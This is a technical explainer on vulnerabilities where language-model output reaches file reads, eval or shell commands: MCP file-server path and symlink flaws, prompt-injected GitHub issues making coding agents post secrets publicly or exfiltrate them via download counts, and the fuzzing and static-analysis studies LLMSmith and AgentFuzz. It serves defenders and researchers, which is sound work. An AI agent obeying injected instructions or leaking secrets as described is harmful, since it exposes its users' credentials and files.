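A flaw is an ordinary one, even in an AI agent, if an outsider can bypass the model and send a value straight to the vulnerable function in the real application. The result of this test can differ between two applications with the same faulty code. In Microsoft's hotel agent, the city reaches eval only after the model has put it into a tool call. If another developer connected a plain web form to the same filter, a visitor could reach eval without a model. The filter would need the same repair in both applications.

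## How a file tool exposes files it was not meant to read

A file tool leaks a document to an outsider only when three things happen. First, the model supplies a path. Second, the tool reads the file at that path into the model's context, the text the model works from. Third, the contents leave the application in a form the outsider can see, such as a reply, a web request or a public comment.

A single message can be enough when the person who sends it also receives the reply, as with the employee who asked the staff assistant for the configuration file and got a database password. In an indirect injection, an instruction hidden in a web page may lead a coding assistant to open a key file on a programmer's laptop, but the reply goes to the programmer, who already has the key. The attacker must also get the assistant to send the contents somewhere else.

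Once a tool reads a file, the contents usually stay in the model's context for the rest of the conversation, so an assistant that reads a password file early on can put the password into a web request an hour later. If another company runs the model, the contents also go to that company as part of the next prompt, even when no attacker sees them.

### How a path leaves its directory

Suppose the developer wants the assistant to read only files in /srv/docs. The table shows five ways it can end up reading files outside that directory.

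| Method | Example | File the tool opens |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reference | /srv/docs/../payroll.csv | /srv/payroll.csv |
| Absolute path | Python joins "/srv/docs" with "/etc/passwd" | /etc/passwd |
| Faulty prefix check | /srv/docs-private/pay.csv begins with "/srv/docs" | /srv/docs-private/pay.csv |
| Symbolic link | /srv/docs/latest is a link to /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd |
| Swap between check and use | a link replaces /srv/docs/report.txt just after the check | whatever the link points to |

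In a path, two dots mean the directory above. The operating system follows them when it opens the file, so a tool that simply puts /srv/docs in front of the model's text can open files anywhere on the disk. Some developers have the tool delete the dots first, but if it does this only once, the remaining characters can form a new pair.

An absolute path starts at the top of the file system. Python's os.path.join function joins a folder to a second path, but it discards the folder when the second path is absolute. The path in the example contains no dots, so a filter that searches for them doesn't catch it. The file it points to lists the user accounts on a Linux machine. On modern systems the file no longer holds their passwords, and researchers often use it as a fairly harmless proof that an attack works.

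A prefix check compares text. A path into docs-private passes a check for docs because the two names start with the same letters, even though docs-private is a separate folder alongside docs.

A symbolic link inside /srv/docs can point to a file outside it, and a tool can't detect this by checking the path's text alone. The tool first has to get the link's destination from the operating system. Even a tool that does this can expose an outside file if someone replaces an ordinary file with a link after the tool checks it and before the tool opens it.

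An attacker who can influence only the path can try parent references and absolute paths on any machine. The prefix mistake helps the attacker only if a neighbouring file or folder has a suitable name. Using a link or a swap requires someone to change what is in the folder. Most visitors to a public chatbot can't do that, but a shared folder or a downloaded software project may already contain a link.

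### The Model Context Protocol's file server

Two of these mistakes occurred together in a program that many developers treat as a guide for their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, and a program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. Anthropic's Filesystem server, one of the standard's reference examples, lets a model list, read and write files, but only in directories that the user names when starting it.

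In *EscapeRoute*, Beber describes two ways to get past that limit, both of which he found for the security company Cymulate. The first, CVE-2025-53110, is the prefix mistake. The server tested whether the requested path began with the same text as a permitted directory's path. A second researcher found the flaw by reading the source code and described it in a post on Embrace The Red, *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*. In the post's example, a user who permits only /mnt/finance/data also gives the model access to /mnt/finance/data-archived.

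The symbolic link flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was in the server's error handling. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the destination was outside the permitted directories. The code that handled this error also handled files that did not exist yet. A new file has no real location to look up, so the code checked its parent directory instead. When a link failed the first check, the same code checked the folder containing the link, found that it was permitted, and approved the path.

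In Beber's demonstration, an attacker with a low-privilege account on the same machine created the link, and Claude ran on behalf of a more privileged user. Claude then returned the contents of the file that controls who may act as administrator. A remote attacker would have needed another way to put a link in place.

During the tests, Claude compared the folder it had read with its list of permitted directories and wrote that the difference might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already returned the folder's contents.

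Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on July 1. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), the advisory for the prefix flaw, and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), the advisory for the link flaw, both give a severity of 7.3. A post by Beber that Intruder reproduces on its vulnerability tracker rates the link flaw 8.4. The advisories list releases before 0.6.3 as vulnerable, while the official record, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), lists those before 0.6.4. According to both, release 2025.7.1 has the fix.

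In August 2025, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31848 · Anthropic · Filesystem Mcp Server+1* (2025) recorded a similar prefix mistake in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally stays within its working directory and asks for consent before going outside it.

A good check also fails if the tool applies it to only one way of reading the file. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reports such a case in an independent MCP file server. The server refused when Eve requested a file through a link that led outside the permitted folder, but it returned the matching text when Eve searched the folder for a word in that file. The search function had checked only the folder where the search began and then followed every link inside it.

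Eve, whose posts carry the description "automated security researcher", published the finding a day after notifying the maintainer, who had not yet confirmed it. However, Eve ran the test on a working copy of the server and also examined several other file servers. The reference server now checks the real location of every entry during a search, and two of the others had similar protection. Eve concludes that the mistake is not widespread.

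### A document converter

Another MCP server, mcp-markdownify-server, converts PDFs, web pages and other material into Markdown, a simple text format. Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-5273, in the server's get-markdown-file tool. If an attacker's prompt reaches an application that uses the server, it can make the tool read any file that the server process can open on its machine.

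Ma and colleagues use this flaw as their example of an attack that depends on a model's decisions, because the model has to select the tool or construct its argument. The converter performs the conversion its name describes, and the harm comes from which file it converts.

When Snyk published the flaw in May 2025, the maintainer had written a fix but not released it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), last changed in April 2026, still describes every version as vulnerable. GCVE (2025), updated that July, limits the flaw to versions before 1.0.0. INCIBE rates the severity at 8.2, while OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) rates it at 6.9. The lower score takes into account that the only known exploit is a demonstration.

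### What an attacker looks for

Attackers look for environment variables as well as configuration files. A file tool can read these variables without running any code because Linux presents each process's variables as a file. Any access keys among them could let an attacker log in to another machine or use a paid service.

Other users' documents can be just as valuable, and an attacker may not have to leave the directory to get them. If a product keeps every customer's uploads in one directory, a tool that checks only whether a path is inside that directory will return one customer's contract to anyone who requests it.

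Secrets also end up in files where few people would look. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes a study by the application security company Apiiro of a settings file that Claude Code keeps inside each project. When a developer approves a command by selecting "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in this file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub pages, containing 2,539 secrets. The secrets included an administrator's key to a database company's cloud account and the owner password of a medical-records database.

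Developers and their agents had published those copies by accident, so nobody needed to attack a file tool to read them. The study is relevant to file tools because of the copies that are still private. The settings file is in the project folder, which a coding agent is supposed to read, so confining the agent to that folder doesn't protect the file. Software that scans for leaked secrets often misses these passwords because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word.

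An agent's permissions determine which other files it can read. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers run coding agents with automatic approval switched on, which gives the agent all of the developer's permissions and very little supervision. Unless something else restricts it, such an agent can open the developer's private keys and email archive as easily as the source code.

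### Leaks from automated build pipelines

Software teams use build pipelines, automatic jobs that test, review or publish code whenever someone changes it or comments on it. Many teams now include a coding agent in these jobs. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, anyone with an account can usually post a bug report on a public project, and an agent may read the report before any person does.

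This arrangement makes all three steps of a leak easy. A stranger writes text that influences the file path. The job often holds secrets, such as the key that pays for the model and a token that permits changes to the repository. Agents commonly post their results as public comments, and no one approves each action.

Microsoft (2026) found a leak of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside such jobs. The developers had anticipated that an attacker might get the agent to run a shell command, so the product could remove secrets from the environment of the commands it started. The file-reading tool lacked this protection. It ran inside the agent's own process, which still held the secrets, and it could open the Linux file that lists them. In the researchers' test, it returned the Anthropic key. Anthropic has since made the tool refuse to open several system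 files of this type.

Novee Security, a security testing company, presented broader findings at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Novee engineer Elad Meged tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on those three companies' own repositories. He used the default configurations for Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, and the configuration Google's documentation recommends for outside input for Google's.

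In the simplest case, a stranger's bug report contains a few commands. The agent's safety check approves them because they only read information, and the agent runs them and posts the output on the public thread, as it does with all its results. Approving the commands would be reasonable if the output stayed private, as would posting the output if it were harmless, but here the output contains a secret and the agent makes it public.

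Anthropic fixed each route that Meged reported and paid him for it, and each time he found another. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, all fixed before Novee published the details. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee also found more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations. These projects may be exposed, but nobody has reported testing each one.

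One of the Claude Code flaws, CVE-2026-54316, shows how hard it is to identify every route by which data can leak. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, and its developers had pre-approved every address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the site counts downloads, so an injected instruction could have the agent request certain files from the attacker's own pages in a pattern that encoded a secret. The attacker could then recover the secret from the download counts, even though the agent never connected to the attacker directly. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163.

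An earlier flaw in the same tool involved the same prefix mistake, but with web addresses. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) reports that Claude Code decided whether to trust a site by checking how its address began. If example.com is on the trusted list, example.com.attacker.net begins the same way but belongs to whoever owns attacker.net.

Meged argues that these flaws all arise because an agent's software judges an action safe at an early stage, and later stages rely on that judgement when it no longer holds. He proposes that the software check again when it uses the result. Novee works on automated security testing, so it has an interest in finding that the problem is widespread, and three vendors are a small sample. But the vendors' advisories confirm several of the flaws, and the file server that blocked a direct read but not a search failed in much the same way.

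File contents can also leak without an attack. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents at more than 300 organisations posted internal screenshots, some showing billing records, to public repositories. Because no injection was involved, resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak.

### When writing a file leads to running code

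Many file tools can write as well as read, and a file they write can cause code to run if another program later loads it. Beber demonstrated this with the symbolic link flaw on a Mac. When a user logs in, a Mac checks certain folders for settings files that name programs to start. The MCP server wrote one of these files through the link, and the calculator opened at the next login. The file could have named a harmful program instead.

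The file server only saved text, which the operating system then ran. The server itself never called eval or started a program. An attacker could do the same by writing to files that list scheduled tasks, or to the source code of any program that someone will run later. If the server runs with administrator rights, the attacker may be able to take over the whole machine.

In a build pipeline, an attacker may not need the agent to write anything. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it used to trust its working folder and load settings and environment variables from files there. A job that reviews a stranger's proposed change runs in a folder containing the stranger's files. Google's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (OSV, 2026) warns that malicious settings in that folder could lead to remote code execution.

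The same advisory covers a second fault. An operator could give Gemini CLI an allowlist of shell commands, but in a mode that approves actions automatically, the program ignored the details of the list, so allowing one harmless command let it run any command. Google rated the two faults together at 10.0, the maximum, and fixed both in version 0.39.1. According to Mynavi News, if an attacker had used them on Google's own project, a stolen token might have allowed changes to Gemini CLI itself, which could have spread to every organisation that installed it.

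Codex reads standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. Its sandbox was supposed to make such files read-only, but a mistake in the rule that decided which files to protect left some unprotected. SC Media describes a job that searched for duplicate bug reports, in which an attacker could get one agent to create an instruction file that a second agent then followed. Checking the second agent's prompt for injected text would have missed the attack, because that agent never had to read the attacker's bug report.

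### Paths that go straight to a web interface

In most of these cases, a model chose the path or passed it on, but a more common flaw in AI products doesn't involve a model. For example, a document assistant might have a download button that sends a file path to the server, which returns the file. If the server doesn't check the path, a stranger can change it to download whatever file they name.

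An attacker can exploit some flaws in AI software, such as the one in Open WebUI, without using a model. Ma and colleagues found that path traversal is one of the main weaknesses among these flaws. A developer who learns that an AI product has leaked files should therefore check its ordinary web requests as well as its tool calls.

The direct route is also easier for the attacker. An attacker who uses the chat window has to get past the model, which may refuse a suspicious request, choose the wrong tool or alter the path. A web request carries the path exactly as the attacker typed it and works the same way every time. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests would not fix the flaw in the download button.

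## How often these flaws are found, and by what methods

Nobody knows how many deployed applications pass a model's output to a dangerous function. The available figures come from researchers who traced source code, attacked running applications or sorted published vulnerability records. Each method misses some flaws, so the figures depend partly on the method used.

### Tracing code back from eval

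In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) searched 11 frameworks for remote code execution flaws using LLMSmith, a tool they had built. A flaw in a framework such as LangChain or LlamaIndex can affect every application that uses the faulty function.

LLMSmith uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it. It starts from the functions eval and exec, which run code, and subprocess.run, which starts another program. For each one, it looks for files that mention the function, works out which functions in those files call it, and repeats the search for each caller. The search ends when it reaches a public function, meant for application developers, or when no callers remain. The result is a call chain, which lists the functions that lead from the public function to the dangerous one.

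Working backwards saves time because LLMSmith analyses only files that could be on the route. It processed all 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds and extracted 51 chains. The researchers compared it with PyCG, an existing tool, which extracted 13 chains and had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours.

LLMSmith doesn't follow the data along a call chain, so the researchers checked by hand whether an attacker could use each one. They could run arbitrary code through 44 of the 51 chains. The other seven account for the reported false positive rate of 13.7%. LLMSmith had traced the calls correctly in most of those seven, but either an outsider could not control the value at the end of the chain or a safeguard contained the code. AutoGPT, for example, ran generated code in a separate container.

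The researchers reported 20 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every framework except AutoGPT. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one, in PandasAI, let an attacker read and write files. LLMSmith searched only for functions that run code, so finding a single file flaw does not show that such flaws are rare. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 through a prompt. The other three needed a specially made file or a direct request to the server.

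The researchers received 13 CVE numbers for the 20 vulnerabilities, but CVE numbers are a poor way to count flaws. Three faulty LangChain functions share one number. The flaw in Vanna.AI has two because JFrog and Tong Liu, the LLMSmith study's first author, reported it separately. Its severity is 8.1 in one record and 9.8 in the other.

### From frameworks to live applications

The researchers then tested whether these flaws mattered in online applications. They searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions, found 453 repositories, and ended up with 24 working candidates with public source code. They used keywords from the GitHub projects' descriptions to pick another 27 candidates without public code, mostly from online directories of AI products.

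An application that seems to run code may only be repeating a model's guess at the result. To tell the difference, the researchers asked for answers that a model of the time could not work out without running code, such as the hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty of the 51 applications answered at least two of three such questions correctly.

The attacks succeeded against 17 applications, allowing remote code execution in 16 and tampering with database queries in one. The researchers could take lasting control of the server in 14 of the 16, and in four they could also gain administrator rights.

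That is a third of the sample, but many of the other attacks failed for reasons unrelated to security. Thirteen applications malfunctioned and ten could not run code. Only two attacks failed because of a recognisable protection. Those two applications ran the generated code in the visitor's browser, so it never reached the server.

Attacks worked on 58.3% of the applications with public code and 11.1% of the rest. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the advantage attackers get from reading the code. They had also chosen the first group because its code called a vulnerable function, which explains part of the gap. The gap is still large without the applications that malfunctioned or could not run code, at 14 of 16 compared with 3 of 12.

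### Prompts written by a fuzzer

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz for *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, the study behind the 1+1 example. The tool uses fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching what happens. Ordinary fuzzers alter their inputs at random, a few bits at a time, which works well for image files but turns an English request into nonsense.

Like LLMSmith, AgentFuzz first finds each call to a sink in the code and traces the callers back as far as it can. It then gives the names in the call chain to a language model. If a function called calculator leads to eval, the model infers that the tool does arithmetic and writes a request to evaluate a sum.

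The fuzzer runs this prompt in the real application, records which functions ran, and gives the prompt a score:

F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P

- S, from 0 to 10, is a model's rating of how closely the functions that ran match the target in meaning.
- D is 1/x, where x is the shortest distance through the code from any function that ran to the sink. If AgentFuzz can find no route, D is 0.
- P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already selected the prompt and 0.1 for each time it has selected the same call chain. It prevents the fuzzer from getting stuck on one idea.

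A prompt rated 8 that came within two steps of the sink and that AgentFuzz had selected once would score 4 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 3.95. These weights make meaning count far more than distance, since a perfect match adds five points and being one step away adds half a point.

AgentFuzz takes the prompt with the highest score and changes it. If the application chose the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request, using a record of earlier attempts to avoid repeating mistakes. If the application chose the right tool but the argument failed a condition in the code, AgentFuzz calculates a value that meets the condition. In the document-search flaw, the argument had to contain a certain label, so AgentFuzz finds the words of the prompt that ended up in the argument and replaces them with text that includes the label.

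Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless test code and reports a vulnerability only if that code also reaches the sink.

The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source applications, each with a web service and more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Their code called a sink in 828 places, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the applications, using an average of about two hours of computing time per vulnerability. Besides eval flaws, the 34 include some that involve database queries or unwanted network requests. The paper lists 23 CVE numbers in its abstract but 27 in a later passage.

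The researchers switched off parts of the method one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Without the prompts based on function names, AgentFuzz found 19 vulnerabilities instead of 34. When it picked prompts by distance alone, it found 27, one more than when it picked them at random.

The researchers were able to exploit all 34 vulnerabilities by replacing the test code with harmful code. For five of the 34, they had to get around restrictions on the code. They needed prompt injection or similar tricks against the model for 14 of the 34, but not for the other 20. The applications ran on GPT-4o, and newer models would probably resist more of these tricks.

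Liu and colleagues also noticed that many developers used prompts for security where ordinary checks in the code would have worked. For instance, Microsoft's TaskWeaver used a prompt instructing its planning model to reject requests that carried security risks. AgentFuzz found an exploitable vulnerability in TaskWeaver too.

### What the 33-fold figure compares

The AgentFuzz paper reports that AgentFuzz had 33 times higher precision than LLMSmith. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that turn out to be real flaws. The figure comes from running both tools on the same 20 applications and comparing the results with a list of 35 verified flaws.

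| Tool | Real flaws | False alarms | Flaws missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 10 | 332 | 25 | 2.92% |
| AgentFuzz | 34 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

AgentFuzz therefore found 3.4 times as many real flaws as LLMSmith. The much larger figure reflects LLMSmith's 332 false alarms. An LLMSmith user would have to sort through 342 reports to find ten real flaws.

LLMSmith's false positive rate was only 13.7% in its own study, where it searched frameworks for chains that began at a public function. In the 20 applications, many of the chains it found led to a sink whose input no user could control. LLMSmith also matched functions by name, which sometimes linked unrelated code, and it could not detect developers' own input checks.

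LLMSmith missed 16 of the 25 undetected flaws because they involved dangerous functions other than the three it looks for. It missed the other nine because of indirect calls, in which a program decides which function to call while it is running.

In the document-search product, the tool that the chat code runs depends on the model's reply, so it can't be determined from the source code alone. A static tracer that works back from eval reaches the tool's search function but can't trace the call any further back. LLMSmith has rules for some indirect calls and handled six of the eight in the frameworks. AgentFuzz avoids the problem by running the application, so that the model's actual reply determines which tool runs.

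AgentFuzz probably missed more flaws than the one in the table. The researchers reviewed 83 of the sink calls that it had classified as safe. Users could not control the input to 78 of them, strict checks protected another four, and one was vulnerable. Exploiting that flaw, in an application called Devika, takes one message to store the harmful text and another to trigger it, but AgentFuzz tests only single prompts. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws in total, though one case is too few for a firm estimate.

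A clean result doesn't prove that an application is safe. AgentFuzz reported no flaws in Vanna.AI or PandasAI, although the LLMSmith researchers had found flaws in both. Either the maintainers had changed the code by then or the fuzzer missed something.

Later work widens the search beyond functions that run code. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, aims to detect what it calls "prompt-to-anything" injection in applications built on language models. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) aims instead to make such flaws harder to trigger. It adds a defence through the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does and the process of calling a tool, and presents this as a complement to other measures.

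### How many published vulnerabilities need a model

Ma and colleagues gathered every entry in three public databases that matched any of 230 software components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities, which they reviewed by hand.

The 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities make up 1.4% of these. In 20 of them, the host application ran generated code or expressions. Seven involved tool actions, a category that would normally include reading a file at a path the model chose, and another seven involved database queries the model wrote.

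The count depends heavily on the definition. An earlier version of the study found about five times as many such vulnerabilities, 205 among the same 2,888, because it also included cases in which the model was only the target, such as attacks that changed its behaviour.

The 1.4% figure also doesn't measure how likely an AI application is to have such a flaw, because the 230 components include file formats, web servers and general machine-learning libraries, many of which never act on a model's output. Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were rated critical. That share is higher than among the other vulnerabilities in the comparison, but the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap.

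### Why none of these figures is a rate

AgentFuzz found flaws in 70% of the applications it tested, and LLMSmith broke into a third of its sample. Neither figure applies to deployed systems in general. AgentFuzz tested only popular open-source projects with a web service, and nearly half of the applications in LLMSmith's sample were chosen because their code called a function already known to be vulnerable.

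Published records have a different bias, because people look for flaws where they can read the code and where someone pays for reports. A well-known project can have many CVE entries because many researchers have examined it, while a company's private assistant may have the same flaw and no entry. The private assistant's code may be worse because fewer outsiders have checked it, or the company may limit who can use it, which reduces the danger. These studies can't show which is more common.

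The samples are also getting old. LLMSmith examined framework versions from 2023 and early 2024, and AgentFuzz tested applications from around the start of 2025. Many of the projects have since fixed the reported flaws, while developers have added new tools and connections. To measure the current rate, researchers would need a random sample of deployed applications and permission to attack them.

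### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could fix these flaws. They tried 20 combinations of five repair agents and four models on the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 others from AI software. Two of the agents handle only Python, so they attempted fewer. A repair counted as successful if the program still built, blocked every test attack and kept its normal functions.

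The researchers tested the repaired code by feeding it prepared malicious outputs rather than using a live model. This suits the purpose, because a good repair has to work whatever the model writes.

On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, about 11 percentage points below their rate on the others. The best combination, the OpenHands agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%), a gap of about 2 percentage points. None of the combinations used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

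| What the application did with model output | Vulnerabilities | Fixed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Used it to choose or fill in a tool call | 7 | 2 |
| Displayed it unsafely | 4 | 1 |
| Parsed or dispatched it unsafely | 3 | 2 |

The researchers suggest that code-execution flaws are easier to repair because an agent can locate the problem at the call to eval or exec. Repairing a tool call is harder because the agent has to block harmful actions without breaking the automation that users want. The smaller groups have too few cases for precise comparisons.

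The weaker results could reflect some other difference between the two sets of vulnerabilities, so the researchers adjusted for the agent, programming language, severity and year. The odds of a successful repair were about 0.58 times those for the other vulnerabilities, and adjusting for each factor separately hardly changed this ratio. Adjusting for every factor together raised it to 0.776. The researchers give no margin of error for that figure, so the difference may be smaller than the average suggests.

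The developers' own fixes were also longer for the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14.

For all five agents, the most common failure was a patch that kept the program working but let at least one attack through. Other patches stopped the attacks but broke something useful. In LlamaIndex, an attacker could get the model to write a database query that created files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). One repair agent added a filter for dangerous words, including "attach", so the program also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The project's developers instead set the database to refuse the dangerous operation, so legitimate queries still worked.

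## Parsing output as data instead of executing it

Many applications that passed model output to eval needed only a value from it, such as a number, a list or a city name. A parser can extract that value without running the output as code, so replacing eval with a parser removes this route to code execution and keeps the feature.

A parser either returns a value of one of a fixed set of kinds or reports an error. Whatever the input, Python's JSON parser, json.loads, can return only text, numbers, true or false, null, lists, and objects (sets of labelled values). A developer can't make a similar list of what eval might do, because it runs its input as code and can call any function within its reach.

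The table shows three Python functions on the same two strings, a list of numbers and a harmless function call.

| Function | `[3, 5, 8]` | `print(1)` |
|---|---|---|
| json.loads | a list of three numbers | an error |
| ast.literal_eval | a list of three numbers | an error |
| eval | a list of three numbers | Python calls print, which writes 1 |

Both strings are valid Python, so the difference comes after Python has parsed them. The `ast.parse` function stops after parsing and returns a syntax tree. For `print(1)`, the tree contains a call, the name `print` and the number 1, but `ast.parse` doesn't run the call.

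Some models write their tool calls as Python function calls. EasyDeL, an open-source library for training and running models, parses such a call into a syntax tree and converts it to a record of the tool call without calling the function. Its parser accepts constants, lists and dictionaries as arguments and raises an error for anything else.

The name of a function or component is a poor guide to whether it parses text or evaluates it. ast.literal_eval is a parser despite its name, while a vLLM component called a tool parser contained an evaluator.

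### The tool-call parser in vLLM

vLLM runs a language model on a server and offers it to other programs over a network. An application sends vLLM a prompt and a list of tools, including the type of each parameter. vLLM converts the model's reply into a tool call in JSON and returns it to the application.

The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, was in the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba. vLLM's documentation shows that Qwen3 models can write each argument as plain text between two tags, so the number 5 and the text "5" look the same in the reply. The parser had to look up the type the application had declared and convert the text to that type.

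vLLM's vulnerable code had a rule for each of the commonest types. It left text unchanged, used Python's int and float functions for numbers, compared true-or-false values with those two words, and sent objects to json.loads. It passed every other type to eval. If an object turned out not to be valid JSON, the parser logged that it "will try other methods to parse it" and passed that text to eval too.

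OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for reaching the eval call:

1. The operator has enabled automatic tool calling.
2. The operator has selected the qwen3_coder parser.
3. The parameter's type is undefined, or the parser does not recognise it.

Ordinary tools could meet the third condition, because the code had no rule for "array", the standard JSON name for a list. If a tool took a list of email addresses, the code would have passed that list to eval in normal use. (The advisory's wording is too broad in one respect, because the code treated a parameter with no type as text.) Anyone who could send requests directly to vLLM also supplied the list of tools and could declare any parameter type they liked.

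The attacker then had to get the model to put code in the argument, but asking a coding model to copy a line of Python into a tool call is an ordinary request.

The attacker's code ran on the vLLM server that hosted the model, before the application received the tool call. The application therefore could not have prevented this by validating every argument, asking a person to approve each call or running its tools in a sandbox.

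Even without an attacker, eval was a poor way to convert these values. If a developer had given a parameter the type "date", the parser would have passed the text 2025-10-20 to eval, which would have subtracted 10 and 20 from 2025 and returned 1995. Python spells true as True, so a JSON list containing true would have caused an error, and the tool would have received the whole list as text.

OSV rates the severity at 8.8 and lists the affected versions as 0.10.0 up to, but not including, 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" and says it would be critical if the attacker did not need valid login credentials. A separate vLLM flaw weakened that protection by letting people use the server without the key its operator had set. NixOS's security tracker describes this second flaw as present from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a range that includes both releases with the eval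 flaw.

Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting vllm package* (2025) credits Levi Gross with the discovery. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, which Wiz labels as AI-generated, the developers added the parser in July 2025 and released the fix on August 20. Wiz also reports that Gemini's automated code reviewer flagged the eval call as a critical vulnerability, but that the developers merged the code without addressing the warning.

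The repaired code in vLLM's later documentation uses json.loads to parse lists as well as objects. If json.loads fails, or the parser doesn't recognise the type, the code tries ast.literal_eval. Text that neither function can parse stays as text. A list of email addresses still arrives as a list, the date stays as 2025-10-20, and a function call reaches the application as an unexecuted string.

The same mistake appeared a year later in Xinference, which also runs models on a server. Hatagale (2026), in *CVE-2026-61539*, reports that Xinference's parser for tool calls from Meta's Llama 3 passed the model's output to eval with two empty dictionaries, which left Python's built-in functions available. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) rates the severity at 10, since an attacker needed no login. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.0, and the developers fixed it in 2.7.0.

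### JSON and a schema

JSON suits most tool calls because models write it well and every common programming language has a parser for it. But Python's json.loads checks only that the text is valid JSON. If a delivery calculator expects a weight and the model supplies a list of names, json.loads returns the list without raising an error.

A schema is a description of the values that a program will accept, and schema validation compares the parsed value with that description. The furniture shop's delivery calculator could use this one:

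```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "weight_kg": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
    "express": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["weight_kg", "express"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The tool call must contain a weight between 0 and 500 kilograms and a true-or-false value for express delivery. The last line rejects any other field, so a model cannot add a discount the developer never planned to offer. A schema can also limit the length of a text field or restrict it to a list of permitted values.

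Python's JSON parser accepts NaN ("not a number") by default, although standard JSON does not allow it. A range check that rejects weights below 0 or above 500 lets NaN through, because NaN is neither less than nor greater than any number. A developer can configure the parser to reject NaN.

When validation fails, the host application should reject the tool call and send the error back to the model, which can retry. Falling back to a more lenient parser is riskier, because an attacker can break the format on purpose to reach it. In vLLM, a malformed object was one way to reach eval.

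### Python literals

Some models write lists and dictionaries in Python's style, with single quotation marks or with True and None, which JSON does not accept. Python's ast.literal_eval function can read these. It accepts literals, which are values written out directly, such as numbers, text, True, None, and lists or dictionaries of them. It can't look up variables or call functions such as print.

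The function does not do general arithmetic either. It can read a list of prices, but it raises an error on "2*3", so it won't work for a calculator.

### A fixed set of actions

A model often needs to choose an operation as well as supply a value. Langroid's document agent asks the model for a line of code, which pandas evaluates. A developer could instead ask for two fields, the name of an operation (sum, mean or maximum) and the name of a column. The host application then looks up the operation in a table that matches each permitted name to a function, and rejects any name that isn't in the table.

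This gives up some flexibility. A user who wants the ratio of two columns has to wait until a developer adds that operation.

Python can look up any method of an object by name, so a common shortcut is to call whichever method of a pandas DataFrame the model names, without checking it against a table of permitted functions. This defeats the purpose of parsing the output as data, because the output can then select methods that write files, or the eval method, which evaluates a string as an expression.

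### Values kept apart from the query

Databases have long been able to keep values separate from instructions. The developer writes a query with a placeholder, such as `SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = ?`, and gives the database the city separately. The database treats the city only as a value, so the apostrophe in L'Aquila can't change the query.

Semantic Kernel's hotel filter could have worked the same way without a database. A fixed function would compare each hotel's city with a variable holding the model's argument, so the framework would not need to generate Python code containing the city name.

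Placeholders work for values but not for table or column names, which have to be checked against a list of permitted names. They also don't help when the model writes the whole query, as in Vanna.AI, because then there is no fixed query text to protect. The database account's permissions have to limit the damage instead.

### A calculator without eval

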